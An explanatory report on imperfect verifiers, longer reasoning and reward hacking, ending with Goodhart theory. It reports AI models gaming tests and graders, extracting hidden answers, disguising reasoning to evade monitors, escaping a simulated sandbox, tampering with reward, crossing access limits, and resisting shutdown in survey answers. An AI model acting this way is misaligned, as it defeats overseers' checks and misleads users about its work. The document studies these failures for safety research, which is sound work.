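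Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Most of the gap came from tasks with poor original tests, so its size depends heavily on the benchmark. The models are also old and the tasks are simple. But the limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose verifier accepts some of its wrong answers.

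Iyengar reports an apparently opposite result on HumanEval+. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both results can be true because a strong model makes fewer mistakes, even if each is harder to catch. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass. About 3% of its passing answers are then wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, about 12% of its passing answers are wrong. A developer who switches models therefore needs to measure the verifier's errors again.

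### Why later attempts are worth less

On a hard task, most of the answers that pass the tests may be wrong. If 0.1% of attempts are right and 1% are wrong but pass, about 91% of accepted answers are wrong. For this task, that share is the same on the tenth attempt as on the first. But a system working through many tasks makes a tenth attempt mainly on hard ones, because it has already returned answers to the easy ones, so the answers it accepts on later attempts are more likely to be wrong.

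Stroebl's team built a simple model of this, using figures from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy. The language model gets 87% of attempts right on these tasks and 13% on the rest. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. The table gives the chances at each attempt, calculated from these figures, assuming the tests rejected all earlier ones.

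| Attempt | The task is easy | Right answer | Wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a false positive is more likely than a right answer. If a false positive does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should stop after two attempts and return nothing. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one.

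If false positives do no harm, more attempts still help, because the alternative is no answer. More attempts produce more right answers, up to a ceiling, but also more wrong ones, whose harm can eventually outweigh the benefit. This differs from overoptimisation, where the answers themselves get worse.

The researchers also measured this directly with 200 programs per task. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. It was often below ten, but some models, including the Code Llama family, could benefit from many more attempts when false positives did little harm. Stroebl's team could not explain this difference between models, and they did not measure how much harm false positives do in real software.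 That harm may range from almost none for a bug in a throwaway script to far more than the program is worth for a bug in security code.

### Why more checking may not help

Another option is to use the extra compute for checking, which works if the additional checks catch different mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight AI judges on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. With very many attempts, extra judge calls lower the ceiling if they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones.

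On MATH-500, the judges accepted 53.4% of wrong answers with nine calls, up from 50.7% with one, and 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1%. They shared many mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The extra calls changed the share of problems solved by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the extra calls led the judges to accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, using nine calls instead of one raised the share of questions solved by 4.8 percentage points.

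Additional tests can also repeat the same error. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model wrote tests to choose among 64 candidate programs for tasks whose descriptions contained a false premise. On HumanEval+, increasing the number of tests from 5 to as many as 30 hardly changed how often the model picked a wrong program when a correct one was available. On MBPP, the improvement was at most about three points. Presumably many of the tests relied on the same false premise.

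Stricter checking can also make results worse. Iyengar found that when a coding agent had only one attempt at each software issue, filtering its work through an AI verifier lowered the share it resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

### Search with a proof checker

In formal mathematics, the verifier can produce almost no false positives. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If no wrong attempt passes, then on the earlier hard task, where 0.1% of attempts are right, the system has a 63% chance of returning a right answer within 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 5,000. With the earlier 1% false-positive rate, that chance could never exceed about 9%, however many attempts it made.

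*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a recent test of such search by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would be important enough for a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with up to $300 of compute and 72 hours.

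A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved Problem 1, a 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums, but this cost $405 and did not count. Epoch AI had set the budget using another model's prices, so Astra's failed attempts had actually cost more than $500 each.

Epoch AI then ran further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which added two more problems. The table covers all attempts, including the original run.

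| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A single attempt would probably have missed the solutions to Problems 548 and 571, so repeated attempts helped, but with diminishing returns. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run, and 172 attempts at 56 other problems solved none of them. The extra runs also differed in more than budget, so they do not show clearly how the number of solutions changes with compute. Failed searches wasted only time and money, because the checker did not accept their unfinished or faulty proofs.

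This reliability required safeguards, because a model could try to redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or run code that tampers with the verdict. Epoch AI used Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator runs separately from the model's workspace and accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the original statement, uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three, and passes when Lean's kernel rechecks it from scratch.

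Errors could still come from bugs in Lean or Comparator, or from a Lean statement that does not match the intended problem. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) predicts that false positives will be "exceedingly rare". Other mathematical verifiers can be less dependable. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from another benchmark because the programs written to check them did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

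Requiring formal proofs makes false negatives more likely, because a model may find a sound argument but fail to write it in Lean. In one earlier case, an 18-page proof of an Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet include. Requiring formal proofs also increases the compute needed for search and restricts it to problems that people can state formally.

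By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. AI can therefore solve some of the problems that Astra failed to solve in Epoch AI's runs, though the count does not show how much compute the other solutions took.

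### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model can also use more compute on a single attempt by reasoning for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning sometimes made answers worse, even without a faulty verifier.

Some of their questions added irrelevant detail to an easy task. A prompt might say that someone has an apple and an orange, add several sentences about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. It tended to consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers.

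In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours predicted grades best, but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned longer. On questions that included irrelevant Python code, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 worse and OpenAI's o3 better.

These results may not generalise. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to find such failures. With longer reasoning, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, and performance declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse. The errors in predicting grades mostly disappeared when the models were given examples of students with their grades.

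Some of the evidence is only correlational. In one setup, the researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. On logic puzzles, the longer answers were less accurate, but a model may write more because it is already confused. When the researchers told models how much to reason, the puzzle results were mixed. The fruit-counting result is stronger evidence because Claude Opus 4's accuracy also fell when they asked it to reason more.

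The team also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed little or no clear trend. Answers to multiple-choice questions like these are weak evidence of how either model would act.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) later reported that more reasoning can also lower accuracy on questions that depend on factual knowledge, perhaps because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

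Changing the training may remove some of these declines. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning before reinforcement learning. After standard reinforcement learning, longer reasoning had no clear benefit. When the training also rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

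## Coding models trained where the tests can be cheated

When a system searches through many attempts, a faulty test leaves the user with one bad program. In reinforcement learning, the fault has a lasting effect because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passes the test. If a coding model can pass without solving the task, some of its training compute makes it better at cheating instead of programming.

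### How cheating uses up the reward

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small Qwen3 models on programming problems with known loopholes. In one setup, the model could supply the code that checked its own work. In the other, a program had to pass only a few visible examples, so it could list the expected outputs without calculating them. An answer earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed either the full tests or the weaker check, so a cheat could earn the same 3.5 points as a real solution.

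The team trained the models with GRPO. The table shows the advantages GRPO would assign in three hypothetical groups of 16 answers to one problem. All the answers compile.

| Real solutions | Cheats | Failures | Measured pass rate | Really solved | Advantage of each passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 13 | 19% | 13% | +2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 63% | 13% | +0.8 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 100% | 6% | 0 |

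The measured pass rate climbs to 100% while the share of real solutions halves. In the middle row, eight of the ten answers that training reinforces are cheats. In the last row, every answer has the same reward, so the model learns nothing from more compute on this problem, even though it can hardly ever solve it. Cheats may also generalize more easily than skills, since one trick can pass the tests on hundreds of problems that each need a different algorithm to solve.

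Commercial training has had similar faults. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze its reinforcement-learning environments (tasks with their tools and graders) for about a month in April 2026 and flagged over 10% of those in use. That figure includes broken tasks as well as ones open to cheating. However, the checks missed some flawed environments, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings.

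Two months earlier, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also started adding too many caveats to its answers, which earned it a reward meant for honesty.

Developers don't always notice quickly when their models exploit a system. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026.

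Models do not always learn to cheat, though. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to produce cheating through reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize cheating from one problem to another. Deng's team used the same model family and did see cheating become dominant, perhaps because each of its setups offered the same loophole on every problem.

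### Predicting when cheating will take over

Rogero cites evidence that models penalised whenever a monitor catches them planning to cheat can respond by disguising their written reasoning while they go on cheating. Deng and colleagues tried to predict, before a training run, when cheating would become dominant. They defined its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers cheat.

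The team collected 325 runs with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. How often a model cheated at the start did not determine the onset. Some models that cheated more at first took much longer to reach the halfway point, and repeated runs of the same recipe also differed.

SimHack simulates such a run without training a language model. For each problem it stores the probability that the model solves it, cheats or does something else. It then repeats three steps:

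1. Draw a group of answers to each problem in the batch, using those probabilities.
2. Work out from the rewards which behaviours training would strengthen.
3. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.

In simplified form, the update is

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Here α strengthens or weakens the model's existing tendencies on a problem, and β adds new ones, including cheating that spreads from other problems. Suppose a model cheats on a problem 1% of the time. If α is 1 for every behaviour and β adds 0.04 to cheating alone, the cheating rate becomes 0.05/1.04, or about 4.8%, even if the model has not attempted that problem again. SimHack uses a few real runs to learn how α and β depend on the sampled answers.

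Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the onset of cheating for eight unseen recipes with the larger one. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. When they instead used five real runs of each target recipe to predict other runs of the same recipe, the error was 23.5%, presumably because the onset varies so much by chance. SimHack also ranked the recipes well by how soon cheating took over, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

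The team then used the simulator to choose four ways of ordering the training problems. In real training with these orderings, cheating began 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orderings. Accuracy before cheating began, counting only honest solutions, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The comparison slightly favors the chosen orderings, because one baseline deliberately put the problems most prone to cheating first.

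Some training choices that help models learn to solve problems properly also made cheating start earlier. Larger groups of answers are more likely to include rare cheats as well as rare correct solutions. If a model cheats in one answer out of 1,000, a group of 64 is about four times as likely as a group of 16 to contain a cheat. Cheating also started earlier when training began with easy problems than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few real solutions compete with the cheats. That would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that cheating took hold on hard problems but not on easy ones.

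SimHack is promising for comparing training recipes, but the evidence covers only two loopholes and models of at most 4 billion parameters. It needs earlier runs on the same problems and a detector for the cheating, so it can't reveal a loophole that nobody has noticed. The detector also flagged some working programs as cheating because the model had supplied an inadequate test with them. Delaying the onset of cheating lets a developer train usefully for longer but doesn't close the loophole.

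### How far the bad behaviour spreads

Cheating in training may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic ran two experiments on this with environments from its own training.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the first study, published in November 2025, in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. Rogero reports that learning to cheat drastically increased other bad behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the problem from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Because the model was given hints, the experiment is better evidence of the effects of learning to cheat than of how often models discover cheating unaided.

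Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is following instructions when it does, so training does not reward it for defying them. Strict instructions not to cheat had the opposite effect, according to The Decoder, presumably because a model that cheated anyway learned to break an explicit rule.

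Inoculation prompting does not fix the tests, so compute can still go into cheating them. Researchers do not fully understand why it works, and Rogero notes that others have found gaps in the protection. In a separate 2025 study, Anthropic found that an effective prompt may be hard to pick in advance. It also found that training for more passes through the data sometimes weakened the effect, so a method that works in a short run needs checking again in a long one.

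In the second experiment, published in August 2026, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as its large Opus models on 80 real environments. Models had cheated in some of them during earlier training, and reviewers had found the others open to cheating. The researchers then placed the model in simulated cybersecurity tests, some based on real incidents from that summer.

The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to outsiders. In other tests it tampered with its own reward, gave bioweapon-making advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The starting model and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

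The two experiments differ in how far the behaviour spread. In the November experiment, it extended to sabotaging safety research. The model in the August experiment took severe harmful actions, but did so to earn a high score. It appeared well behaved when a test had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Differences in the models or in the training could explain the contrast, but the experiments do not show which. The August result means that an ordinary behavioural test could miss the problem if it contains nothing resembling a score.

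A study of OpenAI's o3 gives some further evidence that training can make a model favour its grader more. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader when these preferences conflicted, and increasingly so as training progressed.

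The August experiment makes cheating in training a plausible cause of the real incidents, but it does not prove that it caused them. Another language model simulated every response from the outside systems, and the training concentrated on flawed environments far more than a normal run would. Anthropic says its work to remove such environments is a major reason its public models did better. But it also found that alignment training can substantially reduce reward hacking, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of cleaner environments. Anthropic does not consider cheating the sole cause of the incidents.

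### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how much a model has improved. METR (2026), which independently evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

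GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. It sometimes exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
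| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. Counting cheats as failures is METR's standard method, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a bug as the skill the task was meant to measure. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

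METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those other scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Better detection can reduce uncertainty about whether a model solved a task or cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting cheating on programming problems. An AI judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But even a perfect detector would not show whether a model that cheated could have solved the task without cheating.

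### Do newer models cheat more?

Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. In a report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, they generally did, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a test of whether models exploit test cases, also found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among Claude models. In SpecBench, mentioned earlier, more capable models tended to cheat less. As in the controlled comparisons of model size, capability alone does not determine how often a model cheats.

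Models can still cheat at very high rates. Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems. The auditor classified 63% of the successes as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Telling a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 METR test, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 70% when told "Please do not reward hack". When asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it cheated in 95%.

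More recent results look better for some developers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

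The table's rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker's page, and the other rates come from *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Fakti.bg news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
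| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the newest models rarely cheat on these tasks, while other recent models cheat in more than half of their runs. The gap between the two Google models suggests that a model's developer is a poor predictor of how often it cheats. METR and Gray Swan used different tests, so their rates don't establish that OpenAI's models improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. Models that don't cheat on standard tasks may still cheat on harder versions, according to results from one benchmark that Rogero cites.

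A low rate could also mean that a model recognises when someone is testing it. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, a greater ability to evade monitoring of its reasoning. METR had warned in June that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could be a reason for concern, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. In a later analysis of its own security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed problems this severe. It has since added a test in which the task has no permitted solution.

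Developers have responded by repairing environments, adding monitors and sometimes stopping training. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026. By 31 August it had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some environments were still awaiting review or better monitoring. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August. In September it paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses did not stop new releases for long.

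## Why a proxy keeps helping in some cases and turns harmful in others

Training on text prediction keeps making language models more capable, while optimising against a learned reward model improves answers for a while and then makes them worse. Both proxies are imperfect, but the outcome depends on how large the proxy's errors can get, how those errors relate to true quality, and what a system gives up to score higher.

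### When the error is only noise

In the simplest case, an output's proxy score is its true value plus random noise that has nothing to do with that value. Outputs with high scores are then partly good and partly lucky. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the split, which is exact if true value and noise both follow normal distributions:

expected true value = average true value + (score − average score) × V/(V + N)

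Here V is the variance of true value across answers and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, so half of every gain in score is a gain in true value. Suppose true value and noise each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best-scoring of 100 answers then scores about 3.5 and has a true value of about 1.8. With 10,000 answers, the best score is about 5.4 and the true value is about 2.7.

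If the noise has nine times the variance of the true value, only a tenth of each gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. Extra search is then a poor use of compute, but on average it does no harm. The formula also holds approximately when the noise is small and bounded.

The true score in Gao's experiments rose and then fell, which this formula rules out. Either the noise was of a different kind, or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

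### Rare but enormous errors

Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such errors can cancel the whole benefit of optimisation, even when they are independent of true value.

Suppose the quality of a system's answers follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy measures quality exactly, except that one answer in 10,000, regardless of quality, gets 10 extra points by mistake. The system keeps only the answers that score above a threshold.

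| Threshold | Average true quality of the answers kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

At a threshold of 5, almost every answer kept is an ordinary one with a scoring mistake. In this example, quality would recover at thresholds well above 10, where even answers with the extra points would have to be good. With truly heavy-tailed errors, quality never recovers, because there are always larger mistakes. The theorem also requires the true value to have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, though the true value only returns to its starting level, not below it.

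A KL penalty may not prevent this. Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. If a policy raises the frequency of rewards above 1,000 to one answer in 1,000, its average reward rises by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 from the original policy. Raising the frequency of rewards above a million to one answer in a million adds the same amount, with a divergence of 0.00003. The policy barely differs from the original, so the penalty and any change in true quality are both tiny. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, either change would add about 1 point and produce a divergence of about 1.

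The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty, which could still allow real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Capping the reward rules out the problem, but an agent that trades shares, for example, would then have no reason to care about gains or losses beyond the cap.

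If the true value and the proxy's error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, they found only small gains, on sequences that the chat model would almost never write. If the model used the best of these sequences in 1% of its answers, it would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, but heavy tails do not seem to be the usual reason that reward models fail.

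Kwa and colleagues suspect that a proxy's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers, but for answers within one standard deviation of average it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. Yet answers that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.7, and those that score above 4 only about 0.3, because most of them are mediocre answers with large positive errors. The paper says average quality approaches 0 as the score threshold keeps rising. The limit should be 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to reach a high score. If the errors were equally light-tailed but independent of quality, average quality would grow without limit.

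### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also do harm without any measurement error if it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the example caps the sum of the four squares at 100.

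The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, from an invented starting point with high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system gains a lot of revenue by giving up a little diversity. Later, it gives up nearly all the remaining diversity and well-being for almost no extra revenue, because the proxy doesn't include either of them.

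The loss in this example is limited because no quantity can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one omitted quantity can fall far enough and going too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, every increasing proxy that omits something eventually does harm, whatever algorithm optimises it.

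This result assumes that everything competes for the same limited resources. A large language model can learn arithmetic without losing its knowledge of geography, which helps explain why text prediction has improved so many skills at once. In Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, the agent still learned to steer the plane under a proxy that penalised shooting. But Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubric mainly rewarded completeness, and their model's answers became less concise and less accurate. The theorem also assumes that the system fully maximises the proxy, so it does not show how much optimisation is safe before that point.

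### When optimisation runs into a limit

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains the reversal geometrically. It represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces and corners. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and following that direction within the shape leads to a corner.

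Suppose an agent has six hours for repairs. A real repair takes two hours and a fake one takes one hour. The proxy counts all repairs, while the true reward counts only real ones. On a graph with fake repairs on the horizontal axis and real repairs on the vertical axis, the true reward increases fastest straight up, and the proxy increases fastest along the diagonal, 45° away.

1. Starting from no repairs, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add both kinds equally. At two of each, the proxy is 4, the true reward is 2 and the six hours are full.
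2. The agent can now raise the proxy only by swapping each real repair for two fake ones. It ends with six fake repairs, a proxy of 6 and a true reward of 0.

The two rewards stay the same throughout. The reversal comes when the agent reaches the time limit and has to turn.

Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry to derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy is then at most φ + θ from the true reward, so it cannot lower the true reward while φ + θ is below 90°. In the repair example, φ + θ is 45° on the first leg and about 117° after the turn, so the agent should stop at two repairs of each kind.

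The rule can also stop too early, because it has to guard against losses under every possible true reward within the angle θ. If fake repairs were the valuable ones, continuing after the turn would help, but the agent would still stop. The angle is also hard to know when nobody can write down the true reward.

To see how common reversals are, the team ran 30,400 tests in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of them. The proxies were blends of the true reward and a second random one, so this figure is weak evidence of how often proxies that people design will fail. The tests do show that an imperfect proxy often causes no reversal, even under strong optimisation.

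### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. According to Karwowski and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that no useful proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable in any environment.

Geometry suggests why a proxy can turn harmful. If the proxy and the true reward are arrows p and r, both of length 1, with a nonzero angle θ between them, a small step in the direction p − r raises the proxy by an amount proportional to 1 − cos θ and lowers the true reward by the same amount. A policy that gives every available action some probability can move a little in any direction, so it can take that step. The exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does and one that gives every policy the same score.

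Training on a hackable proxy doesn't necessarily lower the true reward. In most of Karwowski's tests, the proxy was hackable but the true reward never fell. A system that can choose from only a few policies may have no harmful option that scores higher on the proxy. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to trust a proxy under unlimited optimisation, but it doesn't justify rejecting every imperfect proxy.

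### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways that optimising a measure can go wrong, and Gao and colleagues applied this classification to reward models.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | True result as the score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise | The best-scoring answer is partly lucky | Rises, but more slowly |
| Extremal | Optimisation goes beyond the range where the score tracked quality | Longer answers were better in the training data, so the model writes extremely long ones | Can fall |
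| Causal | The score rewards something that goes with quality but does not produce it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information | Rises more slowly or not at all |
| Adversarial | The model manipulates the scoring | A model writes fake comments from its judge | Can fall |

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline they measured to the extremal type. They attribute the slower early gains to noise, and by their formula, retraining the reward model would not reduce that part of the loss. They did not expect adversarial effects because they considered their models too weak to produce them. In Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment, however, a model faked its judge's comments, which suggests that it is no longer safe to assume models are too weak for this.

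These types can overlap. For example, heavy-tailed error starts as noise but can cancel the entire gain. Gao and colleagues also compare their extremal type to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted values. A developer can use the categories to choose a remedy, but not to predict when the true result will start to fall.

### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a fixed objective becomes dangerous once an agent is capable enough. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. Such objectives are attractive because designers can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the agent is then also free to use extreme methods.

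In one example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to prevent shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. This makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. A less capable agent acting at random would probably never get its code accepted.

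Under one definition, performance is catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between two reference points. The higher one is the best result from a policy chosen without any information about the world or people's preferences. The lower one is the result when a very capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead compares the agent with not deploying it and with a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If those score 100 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase does harm but might still score 99.9, which is not catastrophic. An agent that scores 20 has undone most of what people value about the current situation.

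The main theorem concerns how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe:

information ≥ D/p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as the results of arbitrary goals fall further below the safety threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With that value of D and a p of one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

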